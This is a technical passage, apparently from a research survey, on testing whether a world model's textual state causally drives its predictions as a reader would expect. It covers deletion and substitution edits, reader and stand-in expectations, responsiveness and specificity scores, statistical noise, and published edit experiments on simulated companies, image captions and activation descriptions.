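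These figures are a poor guide to the side effects of editing text. According to *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?* (2024), a change spreads between facts that the model stores in similar places in its parameters, even if they are logically unrelated or contradict each other. Changing one line of a textual state leaves every other line unchanged. The "Imagine that" results are a better comparison, and they suggest the later stages will work out some of an edit's consequences and miss others.

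Longer chains of inference are likely to be harder. *RIPPLECOT* (2024) reports that edited models generally do worse as the number of intermediate logical steps increases. A tester should therefore begin with edits whose expected change is one inference away, like the milk in the opened fridge. With longer chains, a model may use the edited statement but fail to infer the change, leaving its prediction the same.

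*EditPropBench* (Kruthof, 2026) tested whether language models can make these repairs in synthetic scientific manuscripts. In one manuscript, the tester changes the size of a dataset from 215 documents to 80, so the description "neither tiny nor sprawling" no longer fits. On average, changing one fact required changes to 15.6 other sentences. Most of these repeated the old number and were easy to fix. Of the sentences that depended on the fact only implicitly, the five systems corrected between 14.8% and 70.5%. A game state is much shorter than a manuscript, and its dependencies are probably simpler, but someone should still check automatic repairs.

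With a simulator, the tester can instead start a game that differs only in where the milk is, replay the same actions, and let the encoder generate the state. This normally avoids contradictions between the edit and the rest of the state. But as with any whole-state replacement, other statements may change too, and a private vocabulary would carry over.

### When two statements do the same job

Suppose that a state contains these two statements, among others:

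- A: The milk is in the fridge.
- B: The fridge contains one item, the milk.

Either is enough to predict that opening the fridge reveals milk. Suppose the model uses both, and predicts an empty fridge if it has neither.

| Statements kept | Prediction |
|---|---|
| A and B | Milk inside |
| B only | Milk inside |
| A only | Milk inside |
| Neither | Empty fridge |

If statements A and B both indicate where the milk is, a tester who deletes one at a time sees no change and wrongly concludes that the model uses neither. Deleting both together shows that the model uses at least one of them. Substituting in only one statement also fails, because moving the milk to the table in A but not in B makes the state contradictory.

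Joint deletion takes many runs of the decoder because the tester does not know in advance which statements overlap, and each deletion requires at least one more run. A state with n statements has n single deletions, n(n − 1)/2 pairs, and 2<sup>n</sup> − 1 possible deletions in all. Those counts are 10, 45 and 1,023 for ten statements, and 20, 190 and 1,048,575 for twenty.

The tester can use less compute by deleting every statement about the fridge's contents and then putting them back one at a time. In the example, either A or B alone restores the milk. But this method fails when statements work only in combination. If one statement places the milk in a basket and another places the basket in the fridge, neither restores the milk by itself, although deleting either one would remove it. Testing both single deletions and single restorations takes roughly 2n runs and covers both examples. It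 still misses cases where either of two separate pairs of statements would be enough, because no single deletion removes the milk and no single statement restores it. The tester can narrow the search by looking first at statements that mention the same object, or at pairs that a classifier marks as implying each other.

### A deletion test used in training

Gao and colleagues already run a deletion test automatically, as one of the smaller rewards in training. They remove each fact from the updated state in turn, run the decoder again, and compare the new prediction with the one from the full state. A fact counts as necessary if removing it lowers the F1 score by more than 0.05. The reward is the share of facts in the state that are necessary.

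The weakness just described matters less in training, because a test that would misjudge which facts the model uses can still encourage it to write shorter states. If a state has four facts, two of which are necessary and two of which duplicate each other, the reward is 2/4 because neither duplicate counts. If the model drops one duplicate, the other becomes necessary and the reward rises to 3/3.

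The threshold also makes the test less sensitive when observations are long. Suppose the full state leads to a prediction with n correct facts and no errors, and a deletion removes exactly one of them. The F1 score falls by

1 − 2(n − 1)/(2n − 1) = 1/(2n − 1).

This fall exceeds 0.05 only if n is 10 or less. With thirty facts, as in the hardest ScienceWorld group, the score would fall by 0.017, and the deleted fact would count as unnecessary even though the prediction had changed just as a reader would expect. If a wrong fact replaced the missing one, the fall would be 0.033, still below the threshold.

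Gao and colleagues also point out that a fact that makes no difference to the current action may matter for a different one. The cheese on the table is unnecessary for "open fridge" but not for "take cheese". If the reward were too strong, the model might learn to discard such facts, so they apply it only late in training, with a weight of 0.1. Adding it to the other rewards shortened the states, raising the ratio of history length to state length from 46.2 to 58.2, without any clear loss of facts needed later. The prediction score at nine steps was 0.570 with it and 0.562 without it, a difference well within the margin of error.

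Because of the same caveat, a tester has to repeat each deletion with several actions before calling a statement unused. The reward also doesn't show whether the model uses a fact as a reader would, since the model that swaps "open" and "closed" would earn as much as the original.

### Which statements to edit

By choosing statements at random from many states, the tester can estimate how the model responds to its text in general, but most statements are irrelevant to any given action. If two statements out of ten matter for "open fridge", the tester needs about 500 random edits to get 100 that should change the prediction. The other 400 serve as control edits.

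Selecting important statements is more efficient, but it can bias the test. If the tester keeps only statements whose deletion changed the prediction, the sample leaves out those that a reader would think relevant but the model doesn't use, which the test is meant to find. The tester can avoid this by having a reader judge relevance from the text and the action before running the model. The results then apply only to relevant statements, not to the whole state.

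Handpicked edits are useful for showing that an effect is possible. Wang and colleagues inserted one false cost into the states of 67 simulated companies and compared how much it damaged different models' forecasts. This is reasonable evidence about that cost, but not about how often false statements in general would affect the forecasts, because other statements might have much larger or smaller effects.

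The choice of which edits to test can change the result substantially. When Cohen and colleagues edited GPT-J with ROME, the model scored 53.8% on logical inferences from randomly chosen facts and 5.5% on inferences from facts about popular subjects. They suggest that popular subjects are harder because more facts depend on them. In a textual state, the location of the milk affects few other statements, while the location of the player affects nearly everything the player can see. An average over both kinds of edit would depend largely on how many of each the tester included.

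Kruthof's results show a similar effect. On the implicit sentences alone, the best language model scored 70.5 points and simple find-and-replace scored zero. On a mixed set that included easy sentences, the largest lead over find-and-replace was 15.4 points. The two comparisons involved different models, but much of the drop in the lead comes from the easy sentences, which find-and-replace can also fix. Kruthof reports both figures, arguing that the implicit sentences alone would exaggerate the language models' advantage and the mixed set would hide it.

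Discarding cases after the edit causes a less obvious bias. Cohen and colleagues count only edits that succeeded and only questions that the model answered correctly beforehand. This filtering is sensible for measuring ripple effects, but it can leave a different set of cases for each model. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) applies the same benchmark to 100 edits and reports that between 18 and 99 remain, depending on the condition, so the scores are not directly comparable. Restricting the comparison to edits that succeeded in both conditions left only eight or nine cases per model for logical inference, too few for a firm conclusion.

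The same problem would arise when comparing leaky and strict models. A tester can replace "the milk is in the fridge" only if the state contains it, and the two models may omit different facts. If each model is tested only on facts it wrote down, a model that writes down very little could do well. The tester can avoid this by inserting the same statement into both states or by choosing histories for which both models recorded the fact. A tester who selects histories this way should report how many were left out.

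Many edits to one state are less informative than the same number spread over many states. If the encoder gets one kitchen wrong, all ten edits to that kitchen may fail for the same reason. In their experiment with the false cost, Wang and colleagues choose only one target week per company, which their models forecast from ten distances. Kruthof calculates uncertainty by resampling whole manuscripts instead of individual sentences. Someone testing textual states could resample whole games in the same way.

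## Fixing the expected change and scoring the response

The tester writes down the expected change before seeing the new prediction, because afterwards it is too easy to find a reading of the text that fits that prediction.

### Four sources of the expected change

| Source | Cost | Characteristic error |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator, rerun from the altered state | High to build, then almost nothing per edit | Follows rules of the world that a reader may not know |
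| Written rule | Some work for each type of edit and action | Wrong in cases its writer did not foresee |
| People who predict before seeing the output | Several people's time for every edit | They disagree, or answer from general knowledge instead of the text |
| Language model standing in for the reader | A few extra model calls per edit | Answers from habit, or shares the tested system's private vocabulary |

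A simulator cannot read the textual state, so someone has to translate the edited text into a starting position. That position should match the text, even where the text is false. Suppose the encoder writes that the milk is in the fridge when it is really on the table. Editing the text to put the milk on the table then changes nothing in the real game, but a reader of the text would still expect the milk to disappear from the reply. The text may also omit things the simulator needs, such as whether the fridge contains butter. The tester can fill these gaps in any reasonable way, as long as both runs use the same additions and only the differences between the two replies count.

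A written rule might be that "open fridge" reveals any object listed in the state as being in the fridge, unless the fridge is locked. This rule covers thousands of edits with almost no extra work, but it gives the wrong answer for cheese in a closed box in the fridge unless its writer accounted for boxes.

People are the most direct source of the expected change, since the question is what a reader would expect. The tester can show them the original state, the edited state and the action, and ask what reply each state should produce. The difference between the two replies is the expected change. Ideally, the readers never see the system's own prediction, because they might repeat it.

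### When the reader is wrong about the world

A reader's prediction can differ from the simulator's output even when the meaning of the text is clear. For example, a game might have a fridge with an electric lock that opens only when the power is on. If the tester changes "the power is on" to "the power is off", a reader who doesn't know about the lock will expect the door to open and the light inside to be off. A model trained on many such games will predict that the door stays shut, which matches the simulator's output. The model fails by the reader's standard, even though it used "the power is off" in its ordinary sense.

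Conversely, the model may predict that the door will open, which matches the reader's prediction but is wrong about the world. The model is still using its text as a reader would understand it.

A tester who has both expectations can separate these cases. Without a simulator, the best precaution is probably to let readers play the game for a while before they write any expectations. They will still miss some regularities that a model has learned from thousands of games. Those mismatches matter because the prediction would surprise anyone who relies on the text, but the remedy is to teach the reader the rule rather than change the model.

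### Predicting a model from its explanations

Nobody seems to have published a test that collects readers' expectations for a textual world state. The closest research is on counterfactual simulatability, which is how well people can predict a model's answers to altered inputs after reading its explanation of an earlier answer.

*Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) describes GPT-4 answering "yes" to "Is it hard to get a BLT in Casablanca?" and explaining that a BLT contains pork, which people in Morocco do not commonly eat. A reader would infer that GPT-4 would also say pork belly is hard to find there, but it answered "no" when asked about pork belly.

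For each explanation, the researchers generated up to ten related questions. People judged which answer, if any, the explanation implied, and the researchers discarded the questions for which it implied none. If C is the set of remaining questions, h(x) the answer the reader inferred for question x, and o(x) the model's actual answer, then

precision = (number of x in C with h(x) = o(x)) / |C|.

On StrategyQA, a set of yes/no questions that each require several facts, precision was between 77% and 84% for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. It fell from 83.4% to 38.2% when the researchers made a model justify the answer it had rejected, so the measure can detect a bad explanation. People's ratings of how plausible an explanation was had almost no correlation with precision (0.01). A textual state could likewise convince readers but be a poor guide to the predictions.

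Even with this narrow question, the readers often disagreed. Their Cohen's kappa was 0.50 on StrategyQA and 0.27 on a task about which of two replies to a post people would prefer. Kappa is (p − c)/(1 − c), where p is the observed agreement and c is the agreement expected by chance, so 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means complete agreement.

Chen and colleagues faced a problem like that of the electric lock. If a model's explanation states that omnivores can use chopsticks, a reader infers that the model will answer "yes" when asked whether pigs can too. But a model that did not classify pigs as omnivores could answer "no" without contradicting its explanation. The researchers had readers fill gaps in the explanation with human knowledge, partly because checking the model's beliefs on every question would take too long. They would therefore count the "no" as a mismatch.

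A precision of 80% on yes/no questions is hard to interpret without knowing how well people would do with no explanation. Later studies therefore often use two phases, as *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) describes. The predictor first sees the original question, the model's answer and the altered question, and then sees the explanation as well.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, turn the difference into a score:

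normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

The explanations raised the predictors' accuracy on GPT-5.2 from 72.5% to 82.05%, removing 35% of their errors. Across 18 models and 7,000 pairs of questions on subjects such as heart disease and income, the share of errors removed ranged from 11% to 37%. Some explanations misled the predictors. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a vehicle continue into four men instead of swerving into four women, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it swerved. For each model, between 5% and 15% of explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer.

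Those predictors were language models, and the benefit was much smaller for human predictors. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) asked 28 people to predict GPT-4's answers. Explanations raised their accuracy from 61.4% to 63.4%, and their average confidence from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, so a reader's confidence in an expectation is a poor reason to trust it. One participant first guessed correctly, but changed the answer because of an explanation that compared mail carriers to people in more dangerous jobs.

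The results also vary with the task. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) reports that explanations from two untrained Qwen models did not help five predictors, which ranged from Gemma-3-12B to Opus 4.8. After the researchers trained the models to explain themselves, the explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, because the explanations were specific, confident and often wrong.

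World models produce free text, which is harder to match than yes/no answers. Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks*, split each explanation into small units and measure the share that appear in the new output. In the human evaluation, the share was 81% to 89% for news summaries and 51% to 59% for medical suggestions. GPT-4 Turbo split 96% of the summary explanations correctly but only 57% of the medical ones, so the medical scores are less reliable.

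In all these studies, the model can answer the altered question without using its earlier explanation. A textual state is the input to the prediction, so editing it tests its causal role more directly. The method of collecting expectations still applies, and it still needs a baseline. If readers who have not seen the state already expect milk in the fridge, a prediction of milk is weak evidence about the text.

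### A language model in place of the reader

Two studies support using a language model to write the expectations. On StrategyQA, Chen and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed with people about as well as people agreed with one another (kappas of 0.49 and 0.50, respectively). For summaries, Limpijankit and colleagues report average kappas of 0.61 between GPT-4 Turbo and people and 0.54 between people. For medical suggestions, the averages were 0.65 and 0.74. But Hong and Roth's language model matched people's yes/no predictions only about 60% of the time, where chance would give 50%. They asked for a guess about the model's answer, whereas the other two studies asked whether a text implied or contained something, so a narrow question about the text is probably safer.

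A stand-in might answer without using the text. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) used language models as stand-ins to predict the output of text classifiers from various explanations. The classifier was wrong on half the test items, so always giving the correct label would score 0.5. Given a task description and the class names but no explanations or examples, the stand-ins scored above 0.7 on several datasets. Adding explanations changed few of their predictions.

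In one test, the classifier sorted biographies into dentists, physicians and surgeons. One method associated dentists with words such as "teeth" and "dentistry", while another listed "professor" and "scholarship" as words that counted against the dentist class. Stand-ins scored an average of 0.712 with either method. Three of the four stand-ins agreed on about 85% of their predictions, presumably largely because they had similar background knowledge. Agreement among several models is therefore weak evidence that they used the text. Poché and colleagues tested models with up to 15 billion parameters and no explicit reasoning, so stronger models may do better.

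In the kitchen example, a stand-in might expect milk because fridges usually contain it. The tester can check for this by deleting the statement about the milk and asking again. If the stand-in's expectation doesn't change, it probably did not come from the statement.

Stand-ins can also predict too much change. In Mayne and colleagues' study, when the tested model gave the same answer to both questions, predictors without an explanation wrongly predicted a different answer in 17% to 39% of cases, and predictors with an explanation did so in 12% to 20%. If a stand-in made this mistake on control edits, a stable model would look unresponsive, so the stand-in's predictions for control edits need checking too.

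The worst error would be to write the expected changes in a private vocabulary shared with the tested system. Suppose the single model in Gao and colleagues' system had swapped the meanings of "open" and "closed", and the tester asked it to write the expected changes. It could make the same swap when it reads the state, and the predictions would then match the expected changes perfectly, even though a person would reject those predictions.

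Using a model from another family is sensible, though the evidence for a family effect is slight. Mayne and colleagues found that a Gemma predictor seemed to favour explanations by Gemma models, while OpenAI's predictors showed no such preference for their own family and Google's Gemini predictor seemed to do relatively poorly with Gemini models. None of these predictors had been trained together with the model it was predicting, and joint training is where a private vocabulary is most likely to develop. The stand-in should therefore not have been trained on the system's states, and people should check a sample of its expectations.

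The stand-in's instructions also matter. In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026), the stand-in is told not to assume that the model will answer correctly. A stand-in for a reader of textual states should instead be told to go by the text, even if it is false or unlikely. It should not try to guess what the tested system will do, because a good guesser that had seen enough examples could learn the swap and predict it. People may need the same reminder. *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (2024) points out that it is hard to ensure people use an explanation and not their knowledge of the world.

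### Responsiveness and specificity

To score a prediction, the tester first extracts its facts. Comparing whole strings works poorly, as *MEMWM* (2026) shows with a kitchen where a clean mug is on the countertop and an apple is in the fridge. An exact match gives no credit for a harmless paraphrase. Word overlap gives a high score to a text that swaps the mug and the apple, because nearly all the words are the same. Where the environment uses fixed templates, the paper recommends extracting facts with written rules, since a language model may fill in facts that the text omits.

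Let F be the facts predicted from the original state and F′ the facts predicted from the edited state. The expected change divides the relevant facts into three sets:

- A, the facts that should appear, which are not in F.
- V, the facts in F that should vanish.
- K, the facts in F that should stay.

Then

responsiveness = (|A ∩ F′| + |V \ F′|) / (|A| + |V|),

specificity = |K ∩ F′| / |K|.

The numerator of responsiveness is the number of facts in A that appeared plus the number in V that vanished. A control edit has nothing in A or V, so only specificity applies. If a reader would accept either the presence or the absence of a fact, the tester leaves it out of all three sets.

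Suppose a state has milk and butter in a closed fridge and cheese on the table. The model predicts that "open fridge" will open the door and reveal the milk and butter. The tester then swaps "milk" and "cheese" in the state. A contains the cheese, V contains the milk, and K contains the open door and the butter.

| Prediction after the edit | Responsiveness | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Fridge opens, cheese and butter inside | 1 | 1 |
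| Fridge opens, milk and butter inside | 0 | 1 |
| Fridge opens, milk, cheese and butter inside | 0.5 | 1 |
| Fridge opens, only cheese inside | 1 | 0.5 |
| Fridge is locked | 0.5 | 0 |

The locked fridge gets half marks for responsiveness because the milk has vanished, even though everything else has too, so the two parts are worth reporting separately. Limpijankit and colleagues' score corresponds to the part for facts that should appear, so it would not penalise a model for leaving the milk in. Neither formula penalises unexpected additions, such as boots in the fridge, so the tester should count those separately.

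An F1 score against the whole expected reply would hide most failures in long replies, just as it hides the effect of deleting one fact among many.

Researchers who edit facts stored inside language models use similar measures. Efficacy is usually the share of edits after which the model gives the new fact. Locality is the share of unrelated facts that stay the same, which corresponds closely to specificity. Efficacy is a weaker requirement than responsiveness, because the edited fact is already in the textual state and the model could repeat it without using it. Responsiveness depends on a consequence of the edit, such as what the player finds in the fridge, so it is closer to the tests of ripple effects described earlier. In both fields, a method that changes everything can score high on one measure, so neither measure is informative alone.

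### Comparing probabilities or comparing text

The simplest comparison uses the model's generated text, which is also what a user would see. But this text can hide a large change in the model's prediction or exaggerate a small one. If an edit lowers the probability of milk from 0.95 to 0.55, the most probable reply still contains milk. If it lowers the probability from 0.51 to 0.49, the reply changes although the prediction has barely moved.

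A tester with access to the probabilities can compare two fixed replies, an old one with milk and a new one with cheese. For a state s and action a, let

L(s) = log p(new reply | s, a) − log p(old reply | s, a).

The effect of the edit is L(edited state) − L(original state), and a positive value means the edit has moved the model towards the new reply. This difference detects partial changes, but it depends on the wording of the two replies. "You see some cheese" and "there is cheese inside" report the same fact, but the model assigns them different probabilities. Unless the edit is a swap, the new reply might become more likely just because the word "cheese" is now in the state.

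Another option is to generate many replies and count how many contain the fact. This credits different wordings equally but is less precise. With twenty replies and a true probability of 0.55, the standard error is about 11 percentage points. It seems best to report both the generated text and a probability measure, since a user acts on the text, while the probabilities can show that a statement has a weak effect.

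### Repeated runs as a noise floor

A model that samples its words at random can produce different predictions from identical input. Even when it always chooses the most probable word, small numerical differences between runs can occasionally change the result. The tester therefore needs to run the unedited state through both the transition and the decoder repeatedly, with the same settings. The noise floor is the rate at which these repeats differ from the original prediction.

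Noise also limits how well any model can score. Mayne and colleagues ran two models repeatedly and calculated that a predictor that always named the model's most common answer would achieve a normalised gain of 77.8% for Qwen3-32B and 91.0% for Gemma 3 27B. The gains from explanations were about 35% for both, so noise explained only part of the shortfall.

### An invented example

The numbers in this example are invented. A tester makes 100 relevant edits and 100 control edits, and repeats 100 predictions with no edit. A prediction counts as expected only if every expected change appears and nothing else changes.

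| Runs | Changed as expected | Changed otherwise | Unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 relevant edits | 70 | 10 | 20 |
| 100 control edits | – | 8 | 92 |
| 100 plain repeats | – | 6 | 94 |

Two readers also independently write down what they expect from each relevant edit, and they agree on 90 of the 100. The tester scores the predictions against the first reader's expectations. For now, we assume that every run comes from a different history.

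The predictions depend on the text, since 80% changed after a relevant edit and only 6% changed with no edit. Of the 80 changes, 70 were the ones the reader expected. Random variation rarely produces the expected change, so it can explain few of those 70. It could explain many of the other 10, because about six in 100 predictions change even without an edit.

The control edits changed 8% of predictions, compared with 6% for the repeats. With 100 runs of each, the 95% confidence interval for the difference is about −5 to +9 points. So there is no sign that rewording or irrelevant changes affect the model's predictions, but these results don't rule out an effect of several points.

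The readers disagreed on ten edits, which makes the 70% less exact. The model made the expected change in between 67% and 78% of the 90 undisputed cases, depending on whether the disputed edits were all among its successes (60 of 90) or all among its failures (70 of 90). A perfect score was also unrealistic. The second reader, in the model's place, would match the first on 90 edits, and noise at the observed rate would reduce that to about 85, so the model's shortfall is closer to 15 points than to 30.

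Agreement on 90 of 100 cases can be less impressive than it looks. If each reader expects the milk to disappear in 90% of cases, they would agree 82% of the time by chance, and kappa would be only 0.44. The tester can reduce this problem by choosing edits with varied expected results.

These figures would suggest that the model usually uses relevant statements as a reader would, at least for edits like these. But about one relevant edit in five had no effect, so the figures wouldn't justify relying on any particular statement. They also don't show whether the predictions are true, because responses were scored only against what a reader would expect.

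### Many edits from one history

Suppose the 100 relevant edits came from only ten histories, with ten edits each. Edits to the same state tend to succeed or fail together, so the test provides less information than 100 independent edits would.

A standard approximation for the effective number of edits is

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ),

where n is the total number of edits, m is the number per history, and ρ measures how alike the results from one history are. If ρ is 0, the results are independent and all 100 edits count. If ρ is 1, every edit to a history has the same result and there are effectively ten. With ρ = 0.3, the 100 edits are worth about 27, and the 95% interval around the 70% success rate widens from roughly ±9 points to ±17. Adding more edits to the same ten histories hardly helps, because even an unlimited number would be worth only about 33 independent ones. New histories are far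 more useful.

The tester can calculate an interval without knowing ρ. A clustered bootstrap draws ten histories at random from the original ten, allowing repeats, keeps all the edits from each one drawn, and recalculates the success rate. After a few thousand rounds, the middle 95% of these rates gives the interval. With only ten histories the interval is rough, which is another reason to collect more. Control edits and plain repeats should come from the same histories as the relevant edits, so that a difficult kitchen affects all three rates.

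Results can also cluster by reader. Mayne and colleagues group their intervals by the five models that made the predictions, since each model has tendencies that affect all its answers. If one person writes all 100 expectations, any misunderstanding they have about the game could affect every score, and adding more histories will not reveal it.

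## Edit experiments on textual states and their results

In the published experiment closest to the kitchen test, Wang and colleagues inserted a false cost of $5,000 a week into the textual states of 67 simulated companies. The scores can be roughly compared with what a literal reading of the false statement implies. Researchers have also edited image captions, descriptions of neural activations, written reasoning and agents' notes, but none of these is quite a textual state.

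### A false cost in a simulated company

The companies run in a simulator from *CEO-Bench* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026), a test of whether AI agents can manage a software start-up. Fixed rules, rather than a language model, determine almost everything that happens to a company. In Wang and colleagues' version, each step is a week, and an agent sets the price, the computing capacity and two kinds of spending. The world model forecasts the company's figures from its past weekly reports and the agent's later choices.

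The textual state contains the latest figures, such as cash, along with short free-text entries about trends and their causes. Unlike the other two environments in the study, this one has no decoder, and the predicted figures are those in the updated state. The false cost can therefore affect the cash forecast only if it leads the transition to output a different cash figure.

The experiment compares two kinds of transition. The recursive transition updates the state one week at a time. For a forecast k weeks ahead it runs k times, and each updated state becomes the input for the next run:

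s<sub>j</sub> = T(s<sub>j−1</sub>, a<sub>j</sub>), for j = 1, …, k.

The structured transition runs once. It receives the original state and all k weeks of actions, and outputs a list of changes for each week, which ordinary code applies to the state in order:

(Δ<sub>1</sub>, …, Δ<sub>k</sub>) = T(s<sub>0</sub>, a<sub>1</sub>, …, a<sub>k</sub>).

A recursive model that took the false cost literally would subtract $5,000 on each run, as long as each new state still included the statement. A structured model would have to include all the subtractions in a single response. Either way, the ten-week forecast should show $50,000 less cash. But recursion gives errors more chances to spread. If the first run wrongly removes half the subscribers because of the false cost, every later run starts with too few.

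### How the forecasts are scored

The score covers four figures: cash, individual subscribers, enterprise seats and open issues. If y<sub>i</sub> is the true value of a figure and ŷ<sub>i</sub> is its forecast, then

score = 100 × [1 − ¼ Σ<sub>i</sub> min(1, |ŷ<sub>i</sub> − y<sub>i</sub>| / max(100, |y<sub>i</sub>|))].

Each figure counts for a quarter of the score, so a cash forecast of $450,000 loses 2.5 points if the true figure is $500,000. The floor of 100 keeps a small error in a tiny figure, such as three open issues instead of one, from counting as a large one. An error in one figure loses at most 25 points, but output that a program cannot parse scores zero.

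The formula does not reproduce every score in the paper. For one company, it yields about 73 points for the structured model's forecast, but the paper reports the equivalent of 92. The calculations below assume that the formula is right.

Wang and colleagues define the damage as the score without the false cost minus the score with it. They do not say how much damage to expect from a model that uses the false cost correctly, but a rough figure follows from three assumptions: the company's true cash in the target week is $500,000, the original forecast is exact, and the false cost changes only the cash forecast. A literal model would then forecast $5,000k too little cash k weeks ahead, and would lose

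100 × ¼ × 5,000k / 500,000 = 0.25k points.

The last column of the table comes from this calculation, and the others from the paper.

| Weeks ahead | Recursive | Structured, after distillation | Structured, fully trained | Literal reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.0 | 6.1 | 3.0 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 13.3 | 5.9 | 1.1 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 11.3 | 5.9 | 2.7 | 1.25 |
| 7 | 11.9 | 5.8 | 0.9 | 1.75 |
| 10 | 12.0 | 3.0 | 0.1 | 2.5 |
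| Average of all ten weeks | 11.1 | 5.4 | 1.7 | 1.4 |

The distilled model was trained only to imitate GPT-5.2, while the fully trained one also had reinforcement learning. Its loss shrinks with distance while the literal loss grows, so their similar averages (1.7 and 1.4) are misleading.

### Too much damage at one week, too little at ten

The $500,000 is a guess, because the paper does not report how much cash companies typically have. Companies in the original simulator start with $1 million, and using that figure would halve the literal loss. Three companies whose forecasts the paper prints as examples had between $3.4 million and $5.2 million, and using those figures would reduce the loss further.

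For forecasts one week ahead, the fully trained model lost twelve times as much as the literal reading implies. Inexact forecasts cannot explain this, because lowering a forecast by 1% of the true cash can increase its error by at most one percentage point. For a company with $500,000, the loss under a literal reading is therefore at most 0.25.

Several other things could explain the average loss. If eight of the 67 companies were nearly bankrupt, with less than $5,000 each, they could lose up to 25 points each and account for all of it. Two forecasts that became impossible to parse would account for most of it. The model may also have subtracted far more than $5,000, or changed the number of subscribers, which a reader would not expect to happen within a week. These explanations have very different implications for transparency, but the published averages don't show which is correct.

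Ten weeks ahead, the loss of 0.1 doesn't show whether the model ignored the false cost or followed it exactly. Suppose two companies each have $500,000 in the target week, and the original forecasts are $600,000 and $400,000. A model that follows the false cost exactly lowers both forecasts by $50,000. The first error shrinks from 20% to 10% and the second grows from 20% to 30%, so the average error stays at 20% and the average loss is zero. Errors of this size are realistic, because the fully trained model's score at ten weeks was 80.7 even without the false cost.

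The score measures damage against what really happened to the company, and a reader's expectation concerns what should happen if the text were true. To compare the model with that expectation, one needs the signed change in the cash forecast, which Wang and colleagues do not report in the main text or the appendices. With c for the forecast without the false cost and c′ for the forecast with it, a suitable measure would be

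r = (c − c′) / 5,000k.

A value of 1 means that the model subtracted exactly the amount the text implies, 0 means no effect, and a negative value means that it added cash. In the example of the two companies, r is 1 for both. Anyone with the saved forecasts and the exact wording of the inserted statement could calculate r without running the models again. The paper does not print that wording, which is needed to tell whether the first $5,000 has already been spent.

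The control, an irrelevant statement about latency, changed the three models' average scores by between −0.1 and 0.3 points, and by no more than 1.4 points at any distance. So inserting text does not in itself damage the forecasts. But the two statements differ in more than relevance, since only the false cost concerns money. A closer control might state that a competitor is losing $5,000 a week. Another useful test would insert a false income of $5,000 a week, which should raise the forecast by as much as the false cost lowers it.

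Without the false cost, the fully trained model was more accurate than the distilled one (87.1 against 83.2), and adding the false cost worsened its forecasts less. These scores don't establish whether its forecasts changed less because it is robust or because it disregards the text.

### Changing the actions instead of the state

Wang and colleagues also ran what they call a counterfactual study, but it changes the actions, not the state. They continued each of 60 other companies in three ways: with aggressive spending on growth, with cost cutting, and with no special policy. For each continuation, the model received the same starting state and that continuation's actions.

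One company started with $811,000. Aggressive growth reduced its cash to about $250,000 after ten weeks, while the fully trained model forecast $595,000. Without a special policy, the true figure was about $807,000 and the forecast was $805,000. The model's forecast therefore moved in the right direction in response to the actions, but by only about 38% of the true fall. The experiment with the false cost lacks this kind of signed comparison.

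After a correction for how similar the continuations were, the fully trained model's forecasts matched the right continuation better than chance across all the companies, but the effect was small. Giving the model the actions from the wrong continuation lowered its score by an average of 0.56 points, and for most companies a sizable share of the forecasts scored exactly the same either way. Earlier versions of the structured model showed no clear sensitivity to the actions.

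The last stage of training therefore made the model more sensitive to actions, so its weaker response to the false cost is probably not due to a general failure to respond to its input. But this result does not show whether the model uses the statements in its state, since a model could respond correctly to "increase advertising" even if it swapped the meanings of "open" and "closed".

### Adding a phrase to a caption

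Image classification is a simpler case of strict mediation, with no actions and no changes over time. Cagliyan, Ozdemir and colleagues (2026), in *Caption Bottleneck Models*, had one model write several captions for each image, usually five, and trained a separate classifier to identify the image from the captions alone. A program replaced any class names in the captions with phrases such as "the object", so the classifier had to rely on descriptions of colours, shapes and patterns. The captioning model stayed fixed, so training could not have produced a private vocabulary shared by the two models.

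To find out which phrases mattered, the researchers erased phrases from training captions and measured how far the classifier's score for the correct class fell. They then took test images from the 20 classes the classifier most often got wrong and added the top-ranked phrase for the correct class to each image's caption.

| Images | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Flowers (Flowers-102) | 60.6% | 72.8% |
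| Everyday objects and animals (CIFAR-100) | 62.3% | 75.2% |
| Birds (CUB-200) | 41.7% | 55.5% |

Adding the phrase removed between 24% and 34% of the errors, so the classifier depends on the text. But this is weak evidence that it uses the text as a reader would. Cagliyan and colleagues chose each phrase because erasing it had lowered the same classifier's score for that class, so it is not surprising that adding it raised the score. For example, if most photographs of one species showed the bird at a garden feeder, "wooden perch" might be the top-ranked phrase for that species. Adding it would then improve accuracy, even though a reader would not identify the species from a perch.

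The paper reports no control edits for this experiment. Adding an irrelevant phrase would show how often predictions change regardless of what the added text says. Adding a phrase from a wrong class would be more informative, because the prediction should move towards that class. People could also read the edited captions and say which class each phrase suggests, without seeing the classifier's ranking.

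People with relevant knowledge could make the edits in the same design. In *Language Bottleneck Models for Qualitative Knowledge State Modeling* (2025), a language model summarises a student's past answers, and this summary is the only representation of what the student knows. If the summary said that a student confuses area with perimeter, a teacher could delete that claim or replace it with a different misunderstanding, and write down which predicted answers should change.

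### Editing a description of an activation

Researchers can also edit a written description of a state that is not itself text. A natural language autoencoder is a pair of models trained on the activations of another language model. The first model turns an activation, here a list of 2,048 numbers, into a written description, and the second turns a description back into an activation. In *VERS*, Vitenko (2026) edited such descriptions to influence how a small language model, Qwen3-1.7B, reasons about maths problems.

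The model often interrupts a solution to check its work, starting a new paragraph with a word such as "Wait". Each description ends with a prediction of what the model will write next, and the edit replaces that prediction with a fixed text. In the doubt edit, the new prediction is "Wait, let me double-check that." In the continue edit, it is another step of the solution.

1. Pause the model just before a new paragraph and generate a description of its activation.
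2. Replace the prediction at the end of the description.
3. Convert both the original and the edited description back into activations.
4. Subtract the first result from the second, scale the difference, and add it to the model's real activation.
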